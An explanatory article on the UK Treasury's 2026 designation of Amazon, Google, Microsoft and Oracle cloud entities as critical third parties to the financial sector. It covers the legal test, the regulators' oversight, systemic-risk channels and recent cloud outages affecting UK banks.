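# The UK's designation of four cloud providers as critical third parties to finance

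## What the Treasury did in July 2026

A critical third party is a supplier to the UK financial sector that the Treasury has designated by regulations because a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and put cloud providers from the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups under the joint oversight of the Bank of England and two other regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Five more suppliers, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, followed in November, bringing the total to nine, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026).

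Until July, the three regulators could impose requirements on cloud providers only indirectly, by telling banks and insurers what to demand in their contracts. The providers had no obligations to the regulators themselves, as Thomas (2026) points out in *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*.

The Treasury made the Critical Third Parties (Designation) Regulations 2026 on 8 July (Digital Policy Alert, *HM Treasury adopted regulations designating 4 cloud service providers*, 2026). The Treasury announced them on Friday 10 July, and they came into force on Monday 13 July. The regulations are secondary legislation, made under a power that Parliament granted in section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, so the Treasury does not need a new Act each time it wants to add a supplier.

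In the press release, HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, the four names are:

- Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL
- Oracle Corporation UK Limited
- Google Cloud EMEA Limited
- Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited

These are legal entities, not brands. "EMEA" stands for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and a SARL is a type of private limited company in Luxembourg and some other countries. Only the Oracle entity is a UK company. The Economic Secretary to the Treasury, Rachel Blake, explained the choice in a letter of 10 July to the Treasury Committee, the group of MPs that scrutinises the Treasury. She wrote that suppliers consist of many companies and that the Treasury's assessment had included "identifying the most relevant entity for designation". HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026)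 quotes the letter, in which the Treasury also describes the four as the largest cloud service providers to the UK financial sector. The Treasury has not published separate reasons for each company.

### Cloud computing and what finance runs on it

Cloud computing means renting computing power, data storage and software over a network from a provider that owns and maintains the machines. A bank that runs its own systems has to buy enough servers for its busiest day, house them in a data centre, secure them, and replace them when they age. A cloud customer can rent extra capacity when it needs it and give it back afterwards. The large providers group their data centres into geographic regions and divide each region into "availability zones" with separate power and networking, so a customer that runs copies of a system in two zones can keep running if one fails.

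Cloud services attract financial firms (the banks, insurers, payment companies, exchanges, clearing houses and others that the regulators supervise) partly for their cost and speed and partly for their resilience. Many of these firms still depend on old in-house systems. In *DP3/22*, a joint discussion paper from 2022, the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA accepted that cloud services can be more resilient than a firm's own technology, and their case for oversight did not depend on in-house systems being safer. They also said that cloud providers' ready-made tools shorten the time it takes to launch a product, and that their data analytics let a business adjust almost in real time. During the Covid-19 pandemic, outside technology suppliers helped financial firms move quickly to remote working.

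It is harder to say how much of British finance runs on the cloud, because the widely quoted figures are old. By mid-2019 major banks ran a quarter of their activities on the cloud, which also carried nearly a third of the country's payments activity, according to Mondaq's *UK regulators proposed framework for critical third parties*. Tech Monitor reported the same year that the app-based bank Monzo ran entirely on Amazon Web Services, while most established banks were moving slowly and typically kept their most critical applications elsewhere. The two accounts seem slightly inconsistent, since payments are not a peripheral activity, though much depends on what counts as an "activity". According to HM Treasury's *Critical third parties to the finance sector* (2022), over 65% of UK financial firms used the same four providers for cloud infrastructure as of 2020. The paper does not name the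 four, so the figure cannot be taken as a market share for the companies that the Treasury designated in 2026.

### The Treasury and the three regulators

The Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, alone decides which suppliers become critical third parties and which lose that status. It generally acts on a recommendation from the regulators, though the FCA notes that it may designate a supplier without one. Before deciding, it must consult the regulators and consider the supplier's views.

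Once a designation is in force, the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA handle oversight. They make the rules for critical third parties, gather information from them and can take enforcement action. They also periodically review whether each supplier still meets the test for designation, and advise the Treasury accordingly.

The three regulators have different statutory aims, which helps explain why Parliament gave the job to all of them. The Bank of England has to protect and enhance the stability of the financial system. It takes stability to mean the steady supply of a few services the rest of the economy cannot do without: making payments, channelling savings into loans and investment, and insuring against risk. It also supervises much of the infrastructure behind those services, such as clearing houses and the main payment systems, and operates CHAPS, the system for high-value payments.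 The PRA, which is part of the Bank, supervises individual banks and insurers to promote their safety and soundness and to help protect insurance policyholders. The FCA is a separate body that protects consumers and the integrity of the financial system, and promotes competition.

A long outage at a cloud provider could concern all three regulators. The Bank would worry about payments that did not settle, the PRA about the condition of the affected banks, and the FCA about customers who could not access their money.

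### From a worry about suppliers to a law

In 2018, British policy still gave financial firms primary responsibility for resisting and recovering from cyber attacks, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2018). The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, was setting standards for how quickly firms should restore vital services after an attack. It planned to base them on the point at which disruption would start to cause material economic damage.

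In 2019, Huw van Steenis, who chaired a review of the future of finance for the Bank, suggested that regulators might have to deal with cloud providers directly, and that the providers might come to resemble regulated utilities. Quartz's *The Bank of England has never inspected a cloud computing facility* reported his suggestion and cited as a precedent the Bank's supervision of Vocalink, a technology company that had become important to UK payments. That year, the Treasury Committee also published a report on IT failures in financial services.

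The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the global financial system, looked at financial institutions' use of the cloud in December 2019. Its report, *Third-party dependencies in cloud services*, concluded that this use did not appear to pose immediate risks to financial stability. But the report warned that reliance on outside providers could make it harder for institutions and authorities to check whether a service met their legal and regulatory requirements, particularly across borders.

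Financial institutions then sped up their plans from the start of 2020, according to FStech's *Limited cloud providers could increase stability risks, warns Bank of England*, which notes that the Financial Policy Committee had already drawn attention to how few companies dominated the cloud market. In July 2021 the committee went further, concluding that growing reliance on a handful of cloud providers and other critical suppliers could increase risks to financial stability "without greater direct regulatory oversight of the resilience of the services they provide". The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, publicly complained about the secrecy surrounding the providers' resilience standards and how they were tested. "It's not consistent with our objectives," he said, according to The Independent's *Bank calls for crackdown on cloud computing risks and ‘secrecy’*.

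That same year the regulators had introduced operational resilience rules for financial firms, covering their ability to prevent, adapt to, respond to, recover from and learn from disruptions. The committee thought these rules would not be enough, and expected some of the further measures to need a change in the law.

In June 2022, the Treasury set out a proposal to close a gap in regulators' powers. Regulators could require each bank to manage its own contracts, but no single bank could manage a risk that arose because many others used the same supplier. A bank also could not always get the assurances it wanted, because the supplier might know far more about its own systems and have more bargaining power. The Treasury therefore proposed that ministers name the critical suppliers and that regulators then be able to set minimum standards for them directly.

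The government put a bill before Parliament on 20 July 2022, and the regulators published their discussion paper the next day. The bill became the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, which added the new powers to the Act of 2000. The regulators consulted on draft rules from 7 December 2023 to 15 March 2024 and published the final version on 12 November 2024. They also replaced the 2022 papers' term "material" services with "systemic third party services", meaning services that a critical third party provides and whose disruption could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system. Most of the final rules apply only to these services.

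The rules took effect on 1 January 2025 but bound no one for more than eighteen months, because the Treasury had not designated any suppliers. During that time, an outage at Amazon Web Services disrupted Lloyds and Halifax, according to City AM's *UK financial system exposed to ‘serious harm’ from AI risks*. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee criticised the slow start and asked for major AI and cloud providers to be designated by the end of the year. Its chair, Meg Hillier, had said she was "perplexed at the apparent inertia shown by the Treasury", according to Computer Weekly's *Tech giants come under watch of UK finance regulators* (2026). In April the Treasury told the committee that it expected to make its first decisions before the end of the year, and it made them in July.

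### What designation is not

The regulators stated in the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) that designation "is not the same as authorisation". A bank or an insurer needs authorisation from the regulators before it can do business in the UK, and they examine it before granting that authorisation. The four cloud companies did not apply for authorisation or receive it.

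The Treasury bases its decision to designate a company on how much damage a disruption to its services could do, not on how likely a disruption is. Blake told the Treasury Committee in a letter that designation implies no judgement on the "quality, security or reliability" of the companies' services. The status is therefore neither an official endorsement that a company can advertise nor a reprimand that its competitors can cite.

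The oversight is also limited to the resilience of services that the companies provide to UK financial firms. It does not cover Amazon's shops, Google's search engine, or the cloud capacity that the same companies sell to hospitals or retailers.

Finally, financial firms must still investigate their suppliers before signing, manage the risks of relying on them, and plan for their failure. Thomas observes that a payments start-up doesn't answer a question about its cloud arrangements by saying that its provider is a critical third party.

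### How the companies and officials described it

Everyone quoted in the official announcements welcomed the designations, but with somewhat different emphases. Blake said they would protect consumers and businesses and also support growth, while the Treasury's text put heavy emphasis on collaboration with the companies. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Blake described the designations to the Treasury Committee as "an important first step". She expected more designations, but only of a small number of suppliers.

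The regulators emphasised the risks more. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said that critical third parties "can introduce new forms of systemic risk". Katharine Braddick, head of the PRA, linked the change to its duty to keep firms safe and sound. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, credited the suppliers with supporting innovation and growth but warned that, with thousands of firms relying on the same suppliers, "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system".

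The government's press release included statements from all four companies. Microsoft's was the warmest. Freddy Dezeure, its deputy chief information security officer for Europe, recalled more than 40 years of work with UK government agencies and said that Microsoft "remains fully committed to complying" with the requirements. Amazon Web Services promised to comply with all applicable regulations and spoke of helping customers meet their own resilience objectives. Oracle expressed support and mentioned innovation and long-term economic growth. Only Google Cloud attached a condition, saying that the framework could improve resilience and trust "with effective implementation and meaningful industry engagement". A company would not air its objections in a government press release, so these statements are weak evidence of what the companies privately think of the rules.

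Hillier welcomed the designations and said her committee would now watch how the regulators put the regime into practice. An IT professional in the UK finance sector, speaking anonymously to Computer Weekly, thought it was a very good idea but wondered whether "it has teeth". The person said that British finance is a small part of these companies' business and that regulators could hardly ban a supplier when the banks "have nowhere else to go".

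## How a cloud failure could spread through the financial system

Most IT failures at banks inconvenience the bank's own customers and threaten no one else. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Treasury Committee letter to bank and building society CEOs* (2025), the Bank of England's view is that a one-off outage at a single firm is not necessarily a risk to financial stability. A failure could become one if it affects a systemically important firm or several organisations at once. A cloud provider with many financial customers can cause that sort of failure.

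The Bank of England's *SS6/24* (2024), the joint supervisory statement that accompanies the regulators' rules for critical third parties, explains how a failure at one of these suppliers could spread through the financial system. The regulators expect each critical third party to apply the explanation to its own services, because what suits a supplier and its customers may not suit the financial system as a whole.

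The model comes from a 2024 paper by the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. *Financial Stability in Focus* separates weaknesses inside individual firms, such as poorly trained staff or a badly planned IT upgrade, from weaknesses in the structure of the financial system. A firm can fix its own weaknesses, but the structural ones could remain even if every financial firm followed all the rules that apply to it.

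### Weaknesses in the structure

Concentration arises when many financial firms rely on one supplier or a few, when a single systemically important firm depends on a supplier, or when several suppliers depend on the same subcontractor. A bank that divides its work between two software companies gains less protection than it might expect if both companies run on the same cloud. Concentration is more dangerous when customers have no workable alternative or cannot move to one quickly and safely.

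Financial firms owe each other money, trade with each other and provide each other with services, so trouble at one can reach the rest. A firm that acts sensibly in its own interest can also make things worse for others. For example, a bank that disconnects from a disrupted clearing house protects its own systems but may leave other people's trades unsettled.

The links between banks and their suppliers are complex and hard to see. A bank may know its own suppliers but not who supplies them, or who supplies the other banks it relies on for payments. It may therefore discover a dependency only when something breaks, and it will find it harder to predict how its response will affect others.

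Common vulnerabilities are flaws that many firms share. The committee's example is the 2020 SolarWinds hack, in which attackers exploited a weakness in widely used software. Shared AI models and shared backup plans could create the same problem. If many firms intend to fall back on the same spare capacity, there may not be enough when they all need it at once.

Finally, the financial system depends on accurate data, including bank balances, prices and records of trades. In January 2023 a ransomware attack on ION, which provides software for clearing derivatives, disrupted the processing of trades, and the loss of data caused further problems for its customers. Restoring the machines may not be enough, because firms also have to check that the data are correct. The regulators' definition of a "CTP operational incident" therefore covers serious harm to financial firms' data or other assets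 that a supplier can access, as well as serious disruption to a systemic third party service. Firms still have to protect themselves, for example by encrypting their data.

### How disruption travels

The regulators describe three channels through which an incident can spread: operational contagion, financial contagion and loss of confidence.

Operational contagion occurs when one firm's disruption stops another firm from doing its work. In January 2024 a ransomware attack took down trading services at EquiLend, a platform for lending securities. Its clients then struggled to meet their reporting obligations and manage their risks, although the attackers had not touched the clients' systems.

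Financial contagion occurs when an operational failure has financial effects that cause further disruption, for instance by leaving other firms short of cash. Banks fund the payments they send during the day with the payments they receive, so they can hold much less cash than the total they pay out.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Bank A is due to send £5 billion to Bank B in the morning, but its cloud provider fails and Bank A can't make payments for six hours. Bank B has to pay £6 billion to Bank C, and Bank C has to pay £5 billion to Bank D. On a normal day, B and C could pay in full from the cash they started with and the money coming in.

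| Invented figures, £ billion | Bank B | Bank C |
|---|---|---|
| Cash at the start of the day | 2 | 1 |
| Payment it expects | 5 | 6 |
| Payment it owes | 6 | 5 |
| What arrives during the outage | 0 | 2 |
| What it can pay on time | 2 | 3 |
| What it has to delay | 4 | 2 |

Bank D receives £3 billion instead of £5 billion, even though B, C and D may have no connection to the failed cloud provider. The shortage shrinks from £5 billion to £4 billion to £2 billion because B had £1 billion to spare and C had £2 billion. If B had started the day with only the £1 billion it needed, and C with nothing, D would have been £4 billion short.

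Nobody has lost money at this point. Once Bank A recovers and sends its £5 billion, all the late payments can go through in turn. But at midday Bank B does not know when Bank A will recover, and has to decide whether to borrow, hold back payments, or both. If the same provider also served other banks that pay B and C, the two would be missing payments from several banks at once, and fewer banks would have spare cash to lend them.

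The Bank of England's 2024 paper describes research by Kotidis and Schreft (2022), who used confidential data to study a cyber-attack on a technology supplier in the United States. The attack impaired several banks' ability to send payments over Fedwire, a large payment system. Other banks received less than they expected and had to draw on their reserves or borrow from the central bank or each other. These measures stopped the shortage from spreading further.

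The Financial Policy Committee expects the UK system to be able to complete critical payments by the end of the day they are due, even in a severe but plausible disruption. In the example, a six-hour morning outage might leave time for that, but one lasting into the night would not.

A cloud outage could disrupt more than payments between banks. Liz Oakes, a member of the committee, said in a May 2026 speech that an outage could also stop firms from posting collateral or make them miss margin calls, which are demands for cash or securities to cover possible losses on trades. A firm that misses a margin call from a clearing house could trigger default proceedings even if it has the money but cannot send it.

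The committee considers loss of confidence the most likely way for an operational problem to cause financial instability. Staff can process some payments by hand when automated systems fail, and a bank that is short of cash can borrow, but banks have no comparable workaround when customers stop trusting them. Customers may also start to doubt healthy banks that seem vulnerable to the same problem, and withdraw their money from those too. Lenders may become reluctant to lend. False reports on social media could speed all of this up. The legal test for designation covers threats to confidence as well as to stability.

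The channels would probably overlap. Bank of England staff have explored a scenario in which a cyber-attack hits a fictional technology supplier to core UK markets during a period of financial stress. The Bank reported in December 2025 that such an attack could speed up the loss of market confidence and make firms more cautious and shorter of cash. In the scenario, coordination between the authorities and the industry made the stress milder and briefer.

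A cloud outage that would be manageable in calm markets could do much more damage during a financial crisis, because operational problems can worsen a crisis that they did not start. In September 2022, a sharp fall in the price of UK government bonds forced pension schemes to find collateral quickly for funds that they used to manage their long-term liabilities. Some of the banks that hold assets for these funds struggled with the number and complexity of requests, and the delays added to the pressure to sell.

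### How much UK finance depends on the four providers

The most common estimate is that two-thirds of UK firms rely on the same four clouds. The Next Web's *The UK just declared Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle ‘critical’* (July 2026) attributed it to the Treasury. The figure is probably old, since it matches the "over 65%" that the Treasury gave in 2022 for 2020. It also counts all firms equally, whatever they use the cloud for, so a small broker that keeps a few files there counts as much as a large bank that runs its payments there.

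A more recent figure covers cloud services across the UK, not just those used in finance. Meg Hillier, the chair of the Treasury Committee, said in November 2025 that the top three providers supplied 73% of these services (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). She did not give a source or a date for the figure.

The Bank of England's *How reliant are banks and insurers on cloud outsourcing?* (2020) reported on a survey designed for the financial sector, which covered the 30 largest banks and the 27 largest insurers, according to Central Banking's *Banks outpacing insurers with cloud adoption*. The survey found that banks used the cloud more widely than insurers, and that both used it mainly to run software and support their IT infrastructure. These results are now mainly of historical interest because they were published in January 2020, before the pandemic accelerated the move to the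 cloud.

*Outsourcing and competition in the banking sector* (Contreras, Eccles and Siciliani, 2026), a Bank staff paper from August, uses confidential data on contracts between UK banks and cloud providers, which may be the best data available. It finds that cloud spending was associated with lower operating costs and higher deposits, mainly at large institutions. This doesn't prove that the cloud caused the savings. But if large banks do benefit most, they have good reason to move more of their work to the cloud, and outages at large banks affect everyone else the most.

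This evidence makes it fairly safe to say that most UK financial firms use at least one of a handful of cloud providers, but it is not enough to estimate what share of the country's payments or lending would stop if one of the four designated providers failed.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) had a major outage on 20 October 2025, starting at 7.48am UK time and lasting about fourteen and a half hours. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the fault was in northern Virginia, in the system that managed the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on.

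AWS ran three copies of the program that updated these addresses, each in its own availability zone. That morning, one copy was running unusually slowly and was still applying an old list of addresses when a second copy applied a newer list and began deleting outdated ones. The slow copy had checked at the start that its list was current, but this was no longer true, and it overwrote the new list with the old one. The second copy's clean-up then deleted the old list, which left DynamoDB's main entry point in the region without any addresses. The automated system could not repair the damage.

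Engineers found the cause within an hour and restored the addresses by 10.25am. Customers could connect to DynamoDB again by 10.40am, but AWS still had trouble starting new virtual servers. The system that managed the underlying machines relied on DynamoDB and had lost its connection to many of them. When the database came back, this system tried to reconnect to all of them and stalled under the load. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers tried several fixes before they slowed incoming requests and restarted parts of the system.

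AWS could start new servers again from about 1.30pm, but many lacked working network connections for a while. Another system, which directs traffic between servers, then wrongly marked some healthy servers as faulty and took them out of use. AWS did not fully restore its virtual server service until 9.50pm. Servers already running before the fault stayed healthy throughout, so the effect on customers depended a good deal on which services they used.

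The failure affected services across the whole region, so running copies in several availability zones did not fully protect customers. It also had some effects outside the region. For example, customers of Redshift, an AWS data analysis service, could not use one type of login anywhere in the world for the first hour and a half, because a defect sent login requests to Virginia. The regulators' concerns about complexity and opacity include hidden dependencies of this kind.

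In the UK, the AWS outage disrupted online banking at Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland, all part of Lloyds Banking Group. The banks restored their services after several hours, according to the IET's *MPs question resilience of UK banking systems after AWS failure*. Financial Institutions News reported that the outage also restricted access to London Stock Exchange Group's data services and the website of HMRC, the tax authority.

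Estimates of the harm from the Amazon outage are poor. The Independent reported 6,925 complaints about Lloyds at 9.31am on Downdetector, a website where users report problems. Worldwide, Downdetector logged more than 6.5 million reports about over 1,000 companies, according to MPA's *Lloyds, Halifax, HMRC all hit by massive Amazon problem*. Many people noticed the outage, but these counts don't measure how many missed a payment or lost money. An analyst in Retail Banker International (2025) put the effect at "up to 25% of UK consumers", which seems to be the share the affected banks serve.

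In November 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked the government for its estimate of the economic cost of the AWS and Microsoft outages that October. Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2025) reproduces the reply from Lord Livermore, a Treasury minister, who began with the government's monitoring of infrastructure and a new cyber security bill rather than a figure. By comparison, the authorities knew that 5.2 million transactions in the UK and elsewhere had not processed correctly during Visa Europe's partial failure in June 2018.

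Lucy Rigby, then Economic Secretary, told the Treasury Committee that the AWS outage had triggered the Authorities' Response Framework, which the financial authorities use to coordinate during an operational disruption.

### Other large outages

About a week after the AWS outage, Microsoft's Azure cloud and its Microsoft 365 office software also had problems. PublicTechnology named NatWest and Heathrow Airport among the UK organisations reportedly affected. The two outages showed that a bank could not avoid the risk just by choosing another large provider.

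The first major outage after the July 2026 designations came on 20 October 2026, exactly a year after the AWS outage. A power problem in a single Google Cloud availability zone in London disrupted several banks, along with courts and websites, according to *Revolut and the Google Cloud outage* (Neely, 2026), a commentary based on press reports. Revolut's app and cards were still not working fully at 5pm. Neely does not say how many payments failed or estimate the losses.

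This outage raises different questions from Amazon's because the initial problem was confined to one zone, and keeping a copy of a system in a second zone should protect against that. Neely blames the design of the affected systems as much as bad luck, and notes that Monzo has built a completely separate backup bank for such a situation. But he thinks regulators should also ask how a problem in one zone reached so many banks at once. They would need to know whether the banks had failed to use a second zone or whether something in Google's systems had stopped them from switching.

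Suppliers other than cloud providers can also cause widespread disruption. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, by Microsoft's estimate. The computers belonged to many different organisations, but they all ran the same security software, which is a common vulnerability in the regulators' model. A bank with its own data centre was just as exposed as one in the cloud.

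There is no public evidence that any of these outages threatened UK financial stability. The Financial Policy Committee wrote in March 2024 that no operational incident in the UK financial sector had yet caused financial instability. The Bank of England did not mention the AWS outage when it reviewed operational resilience in December 2025, although it discussed that year's major cyber incidents at retailers and vehicle manufacturers. The outages lasted hours and do not appear to have caused a run on deposits or a serious shortage of cash at banks.

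In the Bank of England's survey for the second half of 2025, a record 86% of respondents listed cyber-attacks among their top five risks to the UK financial system, and a record 36% listed operational risks. In July 2026 the Bank reported that rapid advances in frontier AI had increased the risks to financial stability from cyber-attacks and operational failures. A deliberate attack could be harder to recover from than the accidents of 2025 and 2026, especially if it corrupted data or happened when markets were already under stress.

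### Whether concentration makes finance safer

Banks had many outages of their own before they moved to the cloud, and they still do. Nine of the largest UK banks and building societies reported at least 158 IT failures between January 2023 and February 2025, totalling at least 803 hours, or about five hours each, according to MoneyAge's *Millions of banking customers hit by ‘month’ of IT outages* (2025). These figures do not separate in-house faults from suppliers' faults, so they are not evidence that the cloud is safer. But Retail Banker International quotes an analyst who blamed failures at Barclays, HSBC and other banks in early 2025 on overloaded older systems.

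Moving away from an old system can also be dangerous. When TSB transferred its customers to a new IT platform in 2018, the platform immediately ran into technical problems that affected all of the bank's branches and many of its 5.2 million customers. Regulators later fined TSB £48.65 million.

The large cloud providers can spend far more on security and backup than a small bank, and they have generally been reliable. The Stack's *Bank of England warns AI could exacerbate concentration risk* describes failures of an entire cloud region as very rare. Technology chiefs in the industry told The Stack that regulators no longer considered it a "must" to be able to switch to a second cloud provider in an emergency.

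Moving to the cloud could make the financial system more fragile even if it makes each bank more reliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten banks run their own systems and each is down for ten hours a year at random times. Any two of them would be down together for only about 40 seconds a year on average. If all ten move to one cloud provider that is down for five hours a year, each bank halves its downtime, but all ten are down together for those five hours. A customer of one bank is better off, unless that customer relied on an account at a second bank for emergencies. The Bank of England may be worse off, because it has to worry about many banks stopping at once.

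Real banks fall between these extremes. They use different services and regions, and some keep important systems in-house, so a failure at one provider would not necessarily stop all its customers. In-house systems at different banks can also fail together, as the CrowdStrike case showed.

The Financial Stability Board said in a 2023 toolkit on managing suppliers that concentration does not automatically create systemic risk, and can sometimes support financial stability by making firms more resilient. It said the danger also depends on what the supplier does, how easily customers could replace it, and how important those customers are to the financial system. The UK regulators, who cite the toolkit in the Bank of England's supervisory statement, accept this but still treat concentration as a weakness because an incident at a heavily used supplier can have a disproportionate effect.

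A ransomware attack in November 2023 shows why alternatives matter when a service fails. It hit ICBC Financial Services, an American broker-dealer that cleared US government bond trades for a group of major trading firms. This caused some disruption in one of the world's most important markets, but traders had several other ways to buy and sell the bonds, and the wider effects were limited. By contrast, a bank whose cloud provider fails can rarely move its systems to another provider within a few hours.

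## How the Treasury chooses a critical third party

### The legal test

The test for designation is in section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, which Parliament added through *Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, Section 18* (2023). The Treasury may designate a supplier only if, in its opinion, a failure or disruption of the supplier's services to financial firms could threaten the UK financial system's stability or confidence in that system. The Treasury can assess the services individually or together, so a supplier might qualify even if no single service would meet the test.

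In forming that opinion, the Treasury must consider how material the services are to activities that are essential to the UK economy or to the stability of, or confidence in, the financial system. It must also consider the number and type of financial firms that use the supplier. The essential activities can take place anywhere, and they can be carried out by firms other than the supplier's direct customers. For example, a clearing house's software may matter mostly because banks depend on the clearing house.

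The Act allows the Treasury to designate a supplier that has only one financial customer. For example, a company that matches trades for a single clearing house would be a likelier candidate than one that runs holiday-booking software for 2,000 financial firms. Those firms could all manage without the software for a week, but a whole market might stop if the trade-matching company failed.

The wording leaves the Treasury a lot of discretion. "Could" requires only a possibility, and the Act gives no threshold, such as a number of banks or a share of the country's payments. The Treasury "may" designate a supplier that meets the test, but does not have to. The Act specifically excludes only the Bank of England, which would otherwise have been a strong candidate because it operates CHAPS.

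### How the regulators find candidates

The process usually starts with a recommendation from the regulators. The Bank of England's *The Regulators’ approach to the oversight of critical third parties* (2024), a joint document with the PRA and the FCA, explains how the regulators choose which suppliers to recommend. They look first at concentration, then at how material the supplier's services are, and then at anything else that could make a failure more damaging.

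The regulators measure concentration by considering how many financial firms use a supplier, across the whole system and within parts of it, and whether any are systemically important. A supplier with few customers overall could therefore stand out if it serves most large insurers.

To assess materiality, the regulators consider how, and how quickly, trouble at the supplier could spread from one financial firm to another. The Financial Policy Committee expects the system to complete critical payments by the end of the day, so a service whose loss would stop payments within an hour is more worrying than one that banks could do without until next week. A service can be vital to one bank without being vital to the system, so a bank's own view of a supplier is not decisive.

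The regulators may also consider whether customers have a real alternative, including whether other providers could take on all of them at once. Another factor is whether the supplier has direct access to customers' data and other assets, because an attack on the supplier could then expose or corrupt them.

The regulators will probably never recommend some suppliers that meet the test. They do not usually recommend a company if they already supervise the resilience of the relevant services, which would probably rule out Vocalink, a payments technology company supervised by the Bank. They leave out companies that provide services only within their own financial group. They are also unlikely to recommend a supplier if another UK regulator achieves comparable results. For instance, banks' dependence on electricity would not by itself make a power company a good candidate if the energy sector's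 rules already made its supply resilient enough. The regulators apply the exclusions for existing regulation to each service separately, so they can still recommend a company when only another part of its business is already regulated.

The choice depends heavily on the regulators' data, which are still patchy. The regulators have relied on one-off requests to financial firms, notifications of important outsourcing contracts, and what supervisors learn in their ordinary work. They had to assess the first candidates without a standard register of firms' supplier arrangements, which will not start until March 2027. They also watch for suppliers that do not yet meet the test but are growing quickly.

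### From recommendation to regulations

HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) estimated that a decision would come about six months after a recommendation.

The Treasury first considers whether the recommendation has merit. If it does, the Treasury writes to the company, explains the process and invites written representations. The Act requires only a "reasonable period" for representations, and the Treasury usually allows three months. During this time the company can ask questions, meet officials, argue against designation and dispute which of its services are systemic.

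The company can also supply data on its services but is not obliged to. This may be a weakness, because a supplier often knows more than anyone else about who uses its systems and for what. The regime lets regulators demand information from a supplier only after designation, and a company that wants to avoid designation has little reason to volunteer evidence that supports it.

The Treasury must consult all three regulators, even when they made the recommendation, and may consult other government departments and public bodies. It then assesses the evidence against the legal test and generally expects to decide within three months of the deadline for representations.

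If the Treasury decides not to designate a company, it tells the company by letter and the process ends. There are no regulations to publish, so the public may never learn that the Treasury considered the company. If the Treasury decides to designate the company, it tells the company which of its services count as systemic and makes the regulations soon afterwards. In July 2026 it published the regulations on a Friday, and they took effect the following Monday.

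Neither House of Parliament debates or approves the regulations, so MPs do not vote on whether Amazon or Bloomberg should be on the list. The Treasury Committee can question ministers about their choices.

The 2023 Act allows a critical third party to challenge certain later decisions by the regulators in a tribunal, such as an order to do something or a public censure, but not the designation itself. A company that objects to its designation would presumably have to seek judicial review, in which a court considers whether the Treasury acted lawfully but does not make the decision again.

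The Treasury can take more or less time than the timetable suggests. In *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties*, the law firm Linklaters considers the British process more flexible than the EU's equivalent, with more time for suppliers to make their case. It also warns that suppliers may have little time between learning of the decision and having to comply, and suggests that they start preparing before anyone contacts them.

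### Why the Treasury designates a company when the rules cover services

Under section 312L the Treasury designates a "person", in practice a company, because a service such as a database cannot owe a legal duty. But nearly all of the regulators' rules apply only to the company's systemic third party services. The main exception is a general duty to be open and cooperative with the regulators.

This split lets the regulators review which services are systemic without the Treasury having to make new regulations, which is useful because cloud providers launch, merge and retire products all the time. The regulators can also treat a group of connected services as one systemic service. For example, if a payments system depends on a provider's database, login and network services, the rules can cover all three to the extent that they support it.

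The regulators can look beyond the systemic services when they need to. They might examine another service that runs on the same technology as a systemic one, or ask about one that is not yet systemic but that financial firms are adopting quickly.

Choosing which company in a group to designate can be difficult, because the company that contracts with UK customers may not own the data centres or employ the engineers who run them. In its letter of 10 July 2026 to the Treasury Committee, which HSF Kramer quotes at length, the Treasury said that it had applied the statutory criteria, consulted the regulators and dealt with the four providers in writing and face to face. It didn't explain how it identified the "most relevant entity" in each group. The most natural reading is that it looked for the company that contracts with UK customers to provide the services.

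The 2023 Act partly deals with this problem by letting the regulators demand information from other companies in the same group. If another fault in Virginia disrupted British banks, the regulators could question those companies even if the Luxembourg company they oversee said it knew nothing about the fault.

The July press release names the four companies but not their systemic services, so a bank cannot use it to tell whether a particular cloud product is systemic.

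### Review and removal

The regulators periodically check whether each critical third party still meets the test, using the same criteria as for a new candidate. They should have better evidence by then, because they can use what they have learned from overseeing the company. They have not committed to a fixed interval between reviews.

After a review, the regulators can recommend that the Treasury remove the designation. They can also change the list of systemic services while the designation stays in place. For example, if most banks moved their payments from a provider's older database product to a newer one, the provider would remain a critical third party, but the regulators might replace the older product with the newer one on the list.

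The Treasury generally expects to remove a designation only if the regulators recommend it. It would again ask the company and others for their views, although the process could be quicker if everyone agreed. The Treasury considers removal important for keeping the regime proportionate. Without it, the list could only grow, and suppliers that had lost most of their financial customers would still have to comply.

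### Eighteen months without a designation

The Treasury has had the power to designate suppliers since section 312L came into force on 29 August 2023. But the regulators' rules did not take effect until January 2025, and a supplier designated before they were ready would have had no detailed requirements to meet. The delay is therefore more fairly measured from January 2025, which makes it eighteen months.

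The dispute became public with the Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage of 20 October 2025. The Treasury Committee wrote to Lucy Rigby, then Economic Secretary, that day to ask why the Treasury had not designated AWS, according to Vixio's *MPs Press UK Treasury On Delays To Critical Third Parties Regime* (2025). The committee also asked whether the Treasury was worried that critical UK infrastructure was running on computers overseas.

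Rigby and two of her officials gave evidence to the Treasury Committee on 4 November. James Fairburn, the official responsible for financial stability strategy, declined to say whether the regulators had recommended anyone. Rigby said naming companies would be commercially and market sensitive. When Harriett Baldwin, a Conservative member, asked whether there would be any designations within a year, Rigby replied, "The short answer is yes, I suspect that there will be." This was the first time the government had given a date, according to FIN.'s *Treasury responds to criticism over delays in designating critical third parties*.

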